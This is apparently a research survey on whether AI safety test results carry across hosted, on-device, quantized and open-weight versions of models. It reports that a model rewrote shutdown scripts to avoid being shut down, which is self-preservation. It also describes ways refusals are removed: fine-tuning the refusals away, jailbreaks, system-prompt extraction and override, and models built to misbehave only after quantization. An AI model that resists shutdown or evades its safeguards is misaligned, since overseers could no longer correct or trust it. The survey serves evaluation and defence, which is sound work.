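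Kaya first measured the effect of an ordinary 4-bit conversion. When given the start of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests after conversion, up from 18.0% before. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But it also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change on either test.

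Any change of this size to the weights might have the same effect. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that even generic disturbances, such as random noise, can weaken safety behaviour. To test this, Kaya made versions of the Qwen and Llama models with fake rounding errors as large as the real ones. Some used the real errors in shuffled order and others used random noise. Their results shifted by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and scaling up the real errors made the effect larger.

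This suggests that the pattern of rounding errors determines whether a model refuses more or less. Two people can compress the same model to the same number of bits with different tools and correctly measure different refusal rates. Kaya's AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B had the same problem as the ordinary 4-bit version, while the Q4_K_M version didn't. The evidence comes from small models, and Kaya was the only human rater. Qwen's harmful answers increased by 19 points according to Kaya's labels, with a wide margin of error, compared with 6 points according to the AI judge's.

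Both Kaya and Kadadekar found only small changes in refusals with Q4_K_M, which is good news for people who use that format. But nothing Kaya measured could predict which versions would change. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama, a standard check of how well it predicts text showed almost no difference, yet it complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks. Kaya recommends using 8 bits if there is enough memory, and otherwise comparing each compressed version with its original. (Failing to find a difference between two versions doesn't prove that they are equivalent, especially if the test was small.)

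Model size probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In the *MOMAT* (2026) tests, attacks succeeded 3 to 4.4 points more often on a compressed 7-billion-weight model and no more often on a 13-billion-weight one, but this compares only two models. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* covers more than 1,500 compressed checkpoints and finds that general performance drops most in small models trained on a lot of text. Many models for phones fit that description, because developers train small models for a long time to make up for their size.

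Besides the weights, software can compress the KV cache, the working memory in which a model keeps the conversation so far. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its text prediction barely changed. Hosted services also compress the KV cache, so running a model on a large server doesn't rule out the problem.

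Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the researchers measure safety. If a model rarely refuses before it is quantized, its refusal rate can't fall much afterward. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gives SmolLM2-135M and TinyLlama 1.1B as examples. The larger SmolLM2-1.7B started with a higher refusal rate, which fell by about 18.5 percentage points at 4 bits.

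Shrinking a model can also damage it so much that it neither refuses nor gives a usable answer. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of unsafe requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7%. But the share of incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%, and its score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. In one example, the model was asked for an insult and got stuck in a loop about "insinuations". An AI judge may count text like this as compliance because it doesn't contain a refusal, even though nobody could use it to do harm.

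The larger Qwen3-4B remained coherent. The original model fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.0% after plain 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ, the other 4-bit method. The difference between plain rounding and the original is only 13 answers out of 300, and could be chance. The rise in compliance with requests to deceive someone, from 42.7% to 53.7%, is less likely to be chance.

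### Compressed files that don't work at all

A safety result means little for a model file that can't produce sensible answers, and a few such files are publicly available. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 GGUF files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. All were general or coding models of at most 8 GB that should have been able to write code. Patodiya gave each file 15 easy programming tasks, then tested the suspicious files on a full set of 164.

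Seven files, or 2.3%, failed almost completely. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed. Asked for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, one of them wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it should do, but no code. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, and about one in seven of the 48 files in that group failed.

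Patodiya's first version of the study described the files as defective conversions. For the later version, Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the developers' original weights without calibration. The results matched the library's files exactly, so the files hadn't been corrupted and the quantization software had run as intended, even though the resulting models didn't work.

Calibration raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four failing levels. The same uncalibrated recipe worked for the smaller 1.5-billion-weight model in the same family, so a registry would have to run each file rather than approve a recipe once for every model. Patodiya's short test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics processor, but the library's pages didn't mention any test or warn users about the failures.

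Patodiya tested only coding, so the 2.3% figure doesn't measure the share of files with unsafe behaviour. The files that passed may also have subtler damage that the study didn't detect. Someone might also compress a model maliciously. Kaya cites earlier work in which researchers built models that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved after quantization. A matching hash would confirm that a user had downloaded the intended file, but not that the file works or refuses what it should.

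Missing information outside the weights can cause similar problems. Two community files for a DeepSeek coding model lacked a chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with these files, and 98 and 101 when the same weights were run with the correct template.

### What else changes on a device

Even an exact copy of the weights would have fewer safeguards on a phone, because the hosted service's filters run on the server. A device maker can ship filters with its product, but they use memory and battery that the model also needs. An attacker can also test those filters as often as necessary without risking an account, and nobody can notice the attempts if the phone is offline.

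Fixes also take longer to reach devices than a hosted service does to apply them. A device maker has to send out an update, and a phone that is offline, full or too old keeps the earlier version. Downloaded files can remain out of date for years. In 2024, the maintainers of llama.cpp, which Ollama is built on, found that some older GGUF files lacked a setting needed to split text into tokens correctly. Two years later, Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 files in Ollama's library still lacked it. Patodiya also rebuilt five broken files, but the library's copies were unchanged two months after the original test. A company that controls both the phone and its software should be able to deliver fixes faster than a public library, at least while it still supports the phone.

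Strangers can send requests to a locally run model if its owner hasn't added access controls, and there may be no provider to log those requests. Patodiya cites an internet-wide survey that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services open to the public, about 155,000 of them running Ollama.

Someone with enough control over the device may also be able to copy the weights, because even if the maker encrypts them, the device has to decrypt them to use them. Secure hardware makes this harder. Anyone who gets a copy can look for jailbreaks without the product's restrictions or try to train the refusals away, as with any open-weight model. How much this adds to the risk depends on what is already available. Google's Gemini Nano 4, for instance, is based on Gemma 4, which anyone can already download.

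On-device use also has safety advantages. A message that never leaves the phone can't leak from a provider's server, which matters if someone is asking about an illness or summarising private email. On-device models are also usually smaller and less capable, which limits the harm they can do. But because messages stay on the phone, the maker can't see how often the model gives harmful answers unless users agree to send reports.

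The product may further narrow what needs testing. If a phone uses its model only to summarise notifications, the maker can fix the system prompt, limit output length and test that one task. That test would no longer be enough if the maker let other companies' apps send the model their own prompts. Even the notification feature has to handle hostile text, because a stranger can send a message that contains instructions for the model.

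The compression studies above tested openly available models, not the ones that Apple, Google and Microsoft build into their devices (Apple's on-device model, Gemini Nano and Phi Silica). A device maker may also train a model with the rounding already in place so that training compensates for the errors, as OpenAI did in the final stages of training gpt-oss. Kaya's experiments don't cover this kind of training, which could preserve refusals better than compressing a finished model.

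To know whether a safety result still holds on a particular phone, the maker would have to test the version of the model it ships. Google's optimizations to Gemini Nano 4, for example, could have made it refuse more or less often than Gemma 4.

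## How is risk assessed once anyone can download and change the weights?

A phone maker can test the version of a model that it ships, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know which version people will run, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. A harmful version may not exist until months after the release.

Most people who retrain a model have ordinary reasons. A hospital might train one on medical notes, or a company on its own code. But someone can also retrain a model to answer requests it used to refuse, or to get better at something dangerous, and the developer has no logs that would reveal it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the weights either. If Meta deleted its own files for the open model Muse Glimmer, people could still download *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy that another company, Unsloth,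 has posted.

Developers of earlier open models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version. Most people will use that version, so the refusal rate is still worth knowing, but a determined attacker will modify the model.

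Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-120b model can score very differently once retrained. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had retrained scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

### What OpenAI reported about the released models

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Most results in their model card describe the models' default behaviour. The table compares the models with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability. The first three rows give the share of answers that an AI grader did not judge unsafe, and the last two give the share of attempts that the model resisted.

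| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations about illegal but non-violent acts | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Difficult conversations about violent crime | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Known jailbreaks asking for help with non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Users trying to extract the system prompt | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Users trying to override the system prompt | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

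OpenAI also tested both models on an older set of disallowed requests, and both scored above 94% in every category. It plans to stop publishing those results because recent models all score too high for the test to distinguish them.

The larger open model behaves much like o4-mini except in the last two rows. The smaller one also falls about 10 points behind o4-mini on violent crime. The system prompt results matter more for an open model than for a hosted one, because the system prompt is one of the few controls a small business running gpt-oss is likely to have. OpenAI acknowledges that such a business may be less able to stop a jailbreak through the system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It adds that the business can train the model to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, but many businesses won't have the skills to do this.

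OpenAI also tested the default version of the larger model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. The default model stayed below High in all three areas the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

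### How OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous

The company then asked what an attacker could turn the model into. It calls its method malicious fine-tuning, and this report uses the general term *worst-case fine-tuning test*. The company assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, and could collect specialist data but not build a comparable model from scratch.

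Wallace and colleagues used the larger model at its highest reasoning setting and the same internal training tools OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They left out self-improvement because the model was far below High in that area and they didn't expect extra training to change this.

They first trained a version of the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell to nearly zero, while its score on a difficult science test stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

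For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing raised scores on these tests. They also trained it on biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had o3, a stronger hosted model, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

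The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could search the web, though the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also built five simulated networks, in which the model had to chain several steps to complete an attack.

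The comparison models were o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

### What the test found

The biology results look like this, with the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison:

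| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

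Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so the retraining mainly gave people access to knowledge the model already had or could look up, and didn't make it a skilled laboratory adviser.

According to Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge and did worse than o3 on the others. In OpenAI's model card, o3 is ahead on that test too. OpenAI's two documents differ because the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card reports results for the released one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

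The fine-tuned version usually matched or slightly outperformed the three other open models. It was similar to Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and a little better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly outperformed all three both before and after the extra training.

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without help. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much. The model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

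OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area.

### The case for releasing it

One argument for publishing the weights was that the model stayed below High. The other was about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI emphasized this more than in its previous releases because it could do so little after publication. Another model doesn't help attackers much if they can already download one that is almost as capable. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

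The comparison put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one respect, because OpenAI didn't retrain the other open models or give them the same tools. Their worst cases could therefore be worse than their scores suggest, which makes it more believable that gpt-oss added little risk.

However, the timing favoured OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, so OpenAI added them to the comparison, and they were close enough to gpt-oss to support the conclusion. The same weights would have counted as a bigger step if OpenAI had published them before those two models came out.

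### METR's review

OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts to check the method before the release. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It published an account of its review in October 2025.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, concerned either the attempt to bring out dangerous capabilities or the tests themselves, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The initial material was about o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and consisted of a draft paper with early results, a description of the training data, and transcripts of the fine-tuned model at work. The reviewers could also question the researchers for an hour.

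METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had been overestimating performance and reran the models on it. It added training data with deliberate errors in lab procedures. It also described its imagined attacker more clearly and published results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, which helps readers distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. METR counts five of the urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. METR cites OpenAI as having adopted nine of the 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers.

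OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold because it beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. It also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later. The fine-tuned gpt-oss passed and failed the same tests. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process and has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

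This weakens OpenAI's first argument more than its second. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model generally scored a little below o3, but not how far o3 was below the High threshold, so scoring below o3 may not be very reassuring.

METR also notes that the assumed attacker profile leaves out one scenario, which METR wasn't asked to consider. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. An attacker could download the start-up's version without needing the money or expertise to retrain the model.

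The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper from its discussion of the missing criteria.

### The baseline moves

Suppose developers publish a model only if it scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. Ten releases in a row could then raise the best available score by 20 points, and each developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

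A developer can argue that withholding its own model wouldn't lower the baseline, because attackers would use a competitor's. That's a reasonable defence of a single release, but every developer can make the same argument, so it doesn't limit how far successive releases can raise the baseline.

In principle, a fixed ceiling would limit the cumulative rise in risk across successive open models, and OpenAI did apply one. But a developer could change an unpublished ceiling without anyone outside noticing. Developers could also report how each new model compares with the best open model from a fixed date. This would show the cumulative rise, although the latest developer would seem responsible for an increase that was mostly the work of others.

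Comparing scores also leaves out how easy a model is to use. A model that matches an existing one on every test but runs on much cheaper hardware gives more people the same capability. Wallace and colleagues mention that their comparison does not account for how easy a model is to fine-tune and run.

### Someone may do better later

OpenAI's test estimates the worst case, and a later attempt could exceed it. The training sets were fairly small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The agent software was basic. Other researchers have improved results with programs that track progress and divide a job among several agents, and these might have helped because many of the cybersecurity failures involved managing time and tools. OpenAI also didn't try restoring the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. If someone finds a new technique,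 OpenAI can't add a safeguard to the gpt-oss weights it released in August 2025, as a developer could with a hosted model.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that few attackers have training tools as good as its own, and that the model had already been through so much training that there may not have been much left to gain. The researchers also tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four points. However, they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but someone searching downloaded source code for flaws could make them in private.

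Newer models also make the old estimate less important. By the time someone finds a much better way to retrain gpt-oss, they can probably apply it to a more capable open model. This argument is fairly convincing for gpt-oss, but it only helps if developers have tested the newer models.

### Have the open models of 2026 had the same test?

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta said in August 2026 it had evaluated Muse Glimmer against the standards in its own framework for open-weight models. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is small enough for a PC with one graphics processor when compressed to about four bits per weight. Meta itself distributes a compressed copy on a page called *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, so complete results would cover both that file and the original.

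Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, followed in October. Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that Meta says it passed release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. Mint doesn't mention a worst-case fine-tuning test.

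Extra safety training should improve the default model, but OpenAI's experience suggests it won't stop someone who retrains the weights. The release criteria could be stronger evidence, depending on whether Meta applied them to the model as released or to a copy it had tried to make dangerous, and on how hard it tried.

The evidence for the earlier, hosted Muse Spark can't show how risky a model is once anyone can download and change its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a section on how the company keeps the weights secure, but that protection ends when the weights are published.

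Meta also limits the risk by keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

It is unclear whether the developers of the leading Chinese open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, carried out a comparable test. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, co-wrote the risk management framework for open-weight models mentioned earlier, but the framework describes how to assess models and contains no results for GLM-5.3. Other developers who use these models as the baseline for a marginal-risk argument, as OpenAI did with Kimi K2, need to know what the models can do after retraining.

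### Which safeguards stay with the weights?

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the filters, but the model's refusals are built into its weights. They protect people who use the model unmodified, including anyone who asks for something harmful on impulse. However, OpenAI's test shows that a capable attacker can remove almost all of them.

Filtering the training data should last longer, because a little retraining can't recover knowledge the model never had. An attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and used only about half as much of several general biology collections.

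To test whether reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't. They concluded that the reduction had brought no easy gain in safety. They also saw a possible advantage in this result, since an attacker who put the missing data back might not gain much.

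This comparison doesn't settle much about filtering in general, because halving some collections is a mild step and the two models may differ in other ways that affect their performance on biology. O'Brien and colleagues, whose 2025 study Wallace and colleagues cite, are more optimistic and argue that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Even a thorough filter has limits when the model can use a browser, because the model can look up some of what it never learned.

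Outside researchers are also testing how long such protections last. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial fine-tuning to test the safeguards of models trained on genetic sequences instead of text. For such models, this kind of test is more informative than a refusal rate, because they can be dangerous without being used for conversation.

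A model's limitations may also protect people for a while. The gpt-oss models work only with text, so they can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment, and OpenAI notes that this limits their use in a laboratory. Muse Glimmer already accepts images, so this protection doesn't extend to all open models.

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace. They don't claim that existing safeguards will be enough. They call for methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

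### What outsiders can test

Open weights are also useful for safety research. Most of the independent evidence on inference software and compression comes from open models, because Kaya, Kadadekar and Pape's team could run the weights on their own machines and change one thing at a time. The weights file they tested also stays the same, so other researchers can test it again later.

gpt-oss writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and reading it can reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought, because its earlier work suggested that models trained not to express bad thoughts may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It also wanted outsiders to be able to study how well this kind of monitoring works. As a result, the reasoning can contain false or offensive material, and OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it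 to users.

Researchers who download the model can publish what they find without the OpenAI approval that METR needed, and they aren't limited to changes that fit into 14 business days. But they start after the release, when nobody can withdraw the model. If they discover that someone can make it far more dangerous than OpenAI estimated, they can still warn the people who run it and influence the next release.

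Repeating OpenAI's own test would also be expensive. The company kept the fine-tuned weights private and described its training only in general terms, to avoid giving attackers a ready-made model. An outside team would have to collect its own data, pay for the computing and train its own dangerous version before it could check the result.

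## When can a result from one access mode stand for another?

A safety result for one access mode can stand for another if everything the result depends on is the same in both. Few developers would want to repeat every test on a hosted service, a phone version and downloadable weights, because worst-case fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's are expensive and some of the repeats would give almost the same answer.

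| What the test measures | What the result depends on | When it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Weights, plus settings such as prompt format and reasoning effort | The weights match, the settings are similar, and refusals didn't hold the score down |
| Refusals and other tendencies | Weights, precision, system prompt and type of task | All of these match and nobody has retrained the model |
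| Effectiveness of filters | The provider's system and the kind of attack | The other service runs the same filters with the same settings |
| Work with tools or heavy computing | The model, its tools and its budget | Users of the other access mode can get similar tools and computing power |

### Knowledge and skill

A model that answers chemistry questions well on its developer's servers should do about as well on anyone else's, if they set it up properly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplies. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This check takes little effort and should catch a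 missing chat template or badly damaged weights, but it can't show that the model still refuses the same requests.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the closed US models without *system-level safeguards* (protections outside the weights, such as filters). Those scores are a better guide to what the models can do than to what the public can get from them. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the weights, so some scores could still be too low.

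Even careful tests of the same model can give slightly different scores, so a gap of two or three points between access modes needn't mean that the models differ. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported 24% for the same model.

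### Refusals and other tendencies

Refusals carry over less reliably, because compressing the weights or changing the system prompt can alter them. They can also depend on the type of task. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, which it worked through in many steps with tools. A developer that tests a model as a chatbot and then sells it for use in agents can't assume the refusal rate still applies, even if the weights are identical.

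Other tendencies can change with the configuration. DeepSeek commissioned the research organisation Concordia AI to test an August 2026 version of its largest model with and without additional guardrails. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the additional guardrails and 12% with them. The model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test, so both percentages may be poor guides to real use. Even so, the 12% result alone would give readers a poor idea of how the model behaved without the additional guardrails.

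### Effectiveness of filters

A filter's results apply only to services that use it, and even there they depend on what the attacker asks for. When Concordia AI attacked DeepSeek's model with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so the biology result alone would overstate the protection in other areas.

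Concordia did all its testing through an API. Its results from tests without guardrails are a reasonable guide to how an unmodified download behaves if the API served the same weights at the same precision. They don't cover what someone could do by retraining the weights, which API users can't do.

Tests of single requests can also underestimate how well a hosted service protects people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists other measures available to closed developers, such as detecting misuse, controlling who has access and withdrawing a model. An attacker who needs 200 attempts to get past a filter may lose their account after 20, but a test that scores each request separately won't show this.

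### Tools and computing power

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. This result applies to anyone who can give the model similar software and the same token limit. A private machine that handled 20 tokens a second would need about 58 days for one full attempt, or somewhat less in practice because models read faster than they write. A customer of a large inference host could run several attempts at once.

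UK AISI and CAISI published these results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and the way the model was hosted let them run only some of their usual tests. The score should still be a good guide to the released weights if Moonshot published the same weights that were tested. The weights could probably score higher with retraining, which nobody outside Moonshot could have done yet.

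### The bounding argument

Sometimes a result for one access mode can set a limit for another without matching it. Suppose a tester has found the most dangerous help that anyone could get from gpt-oss-120b by any means, including retraining. A customer who uses the same model through a host such as Together AI can send prompts and change some settings. Someone with the weights can do all of that and more, so the customer can't get more dangerous help than the tester found. In symbols,

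$$\max_{a \in A} h(a) \le \max_{w \in W} h(w) \quad \text{if } A \subseteq W$$

where *A* is the set of things a user can do through the API, *W* is the set of things someone can do with the weights, and *h* is how much dangerous help each of them produces. The largest value in a whole set can't be smaller than the largest value in part of it.

If the worst case for the open weights is tolerable, misuse of the API is tolerable too, even if every filter on the hosted service fails. Reaching this conclusion therefore doesn't require testing the filters. The conclusion also covers compressed copies, because anyone who has the original weights can compress them.

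A test of the open weights doesn't set an upper limit on what the hosted version can do if API users can do something that people with the weights can't. The hosted version may have tools that nobody else can use, such as search over a private database of scientific papers. It may run on far more computing power than the assumed attacker could afford, which would let it reason for longer or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. The provider may also have trained it further since releasing the weights. Similarly, a test of Gemma 4 sets no limit on a phone model like Gemini Nano 4 if Google's changes to Gemma 4 included more training.

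A developer can close some of these gaps by giving the open model equivalent tools during the test, as OpenAI did when it gave gpt-oss a browser. But someone may still get better results from the model than the testers did, so the reliability of the limit depends on the quality of the test.

The argument also covers only how much help one person could get, not how many people will try to get it. A hosted chatbot reaches millions of people who couldn't run or retrain a large model, so it could be involved in more harm overall even if the most capable attacker prefers the open weights.

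A worst-case result also doesn't describe ordinary use. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot responds to someone in distress. A test in which experts retrain the weights to help with laboratory work doesn't measure that, or how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions.

A good safety result through the API sets no upper limit on the danger from the open weights, because the API's filters may account for the whole result. But if people can get dangerous help through a filtered API, and the service adds no special tools or training, someone with the weights can get at least as much.

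### How close is close enough?

Where two access modes are similar but not identical, a developer may want to show that they behave alike. The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests three set-ups of one model on separate samples of 500 harmful requests each:

| Set-up (invented) | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no filter | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| 4-bit build, no filter | 35 of 500 | 7% |
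| Hosted API: original weights plus a filter | 5 of 500 | 1% |

The filter stops three quarters of the harmful answers, which brings the API's rate down from 4% to 1%. If the developer published only the 1%, readers couldn't tell whether the model rarely produces harmful answers or the filter blocks most of them. Someone planning to download the weights needs the 4% figure, and someone planning to run the small version needs the 7% figure.

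The developer would like to claim that the 4-bit build is as safe as the original. Before the test, it should decide how large a difference it would accept, called the *margin*. Suppose it chooses 2 points. The measured difference is 3 points, and its standard error, which shows how much it would vary between samples of this size, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{500}} \approx 0.0144$$

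or 1.44 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie between −2 and 2. It doesn't, so the developer can't make the claim. The true difference could be almost nothing or nearly 6 points.

An ordinary significance test can mislead here because it checks only whether the evidence rules out a difference of zero. Suppose the 4-bit build had given 25 harmful answers, or 5%. The interval for the difference would then run from about −1.6 to 3.6 points. Because this range includes zero, a developer could report "no significant difference" even though the build might be 3 points worse.

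A larger test would help. Suppose both builds really have a rate of 4%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that the 4-bit build is no more than 2 points worse, using a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The number of requests for each build is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 2.5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Ruling out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction would take about 2,000 requests each. A safety tester may not need to test both directions, since few people would object if the compressed copy gave fewer harmful answers, though it might do so by refusing harmless requests as well.

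Sending the same requests to both builds can greatly reduce the number of requests needed, because differences between the samples no longer add noise. If the builds got different verdicts on only 3% of requests, and the changes cancelled out, about 600 requests would be enough. Some of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed more verdicts than that, so this reduction isn't guaranteed.

The choice of margin matters more than this arithmetic. An increase from 4% to 6% means 50% more harmful answers, which might be acceptable for rude jokes but not for questions about nerve agents. Cutting the margin to 1 point would raise the number of requests for each build from 1,500 to about 6,000. A developer that chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any two builds look equivalent.

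### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should always publish two sets of results. *Pre-mitigation* results come from a version that doesn't refuse anything, and show roughly what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. *Post-mitigation* results come from the version with its safeguards, and show how well those work. The researchers, who are at the nonprofit FAR.AI, link the combinations to decisions about release:

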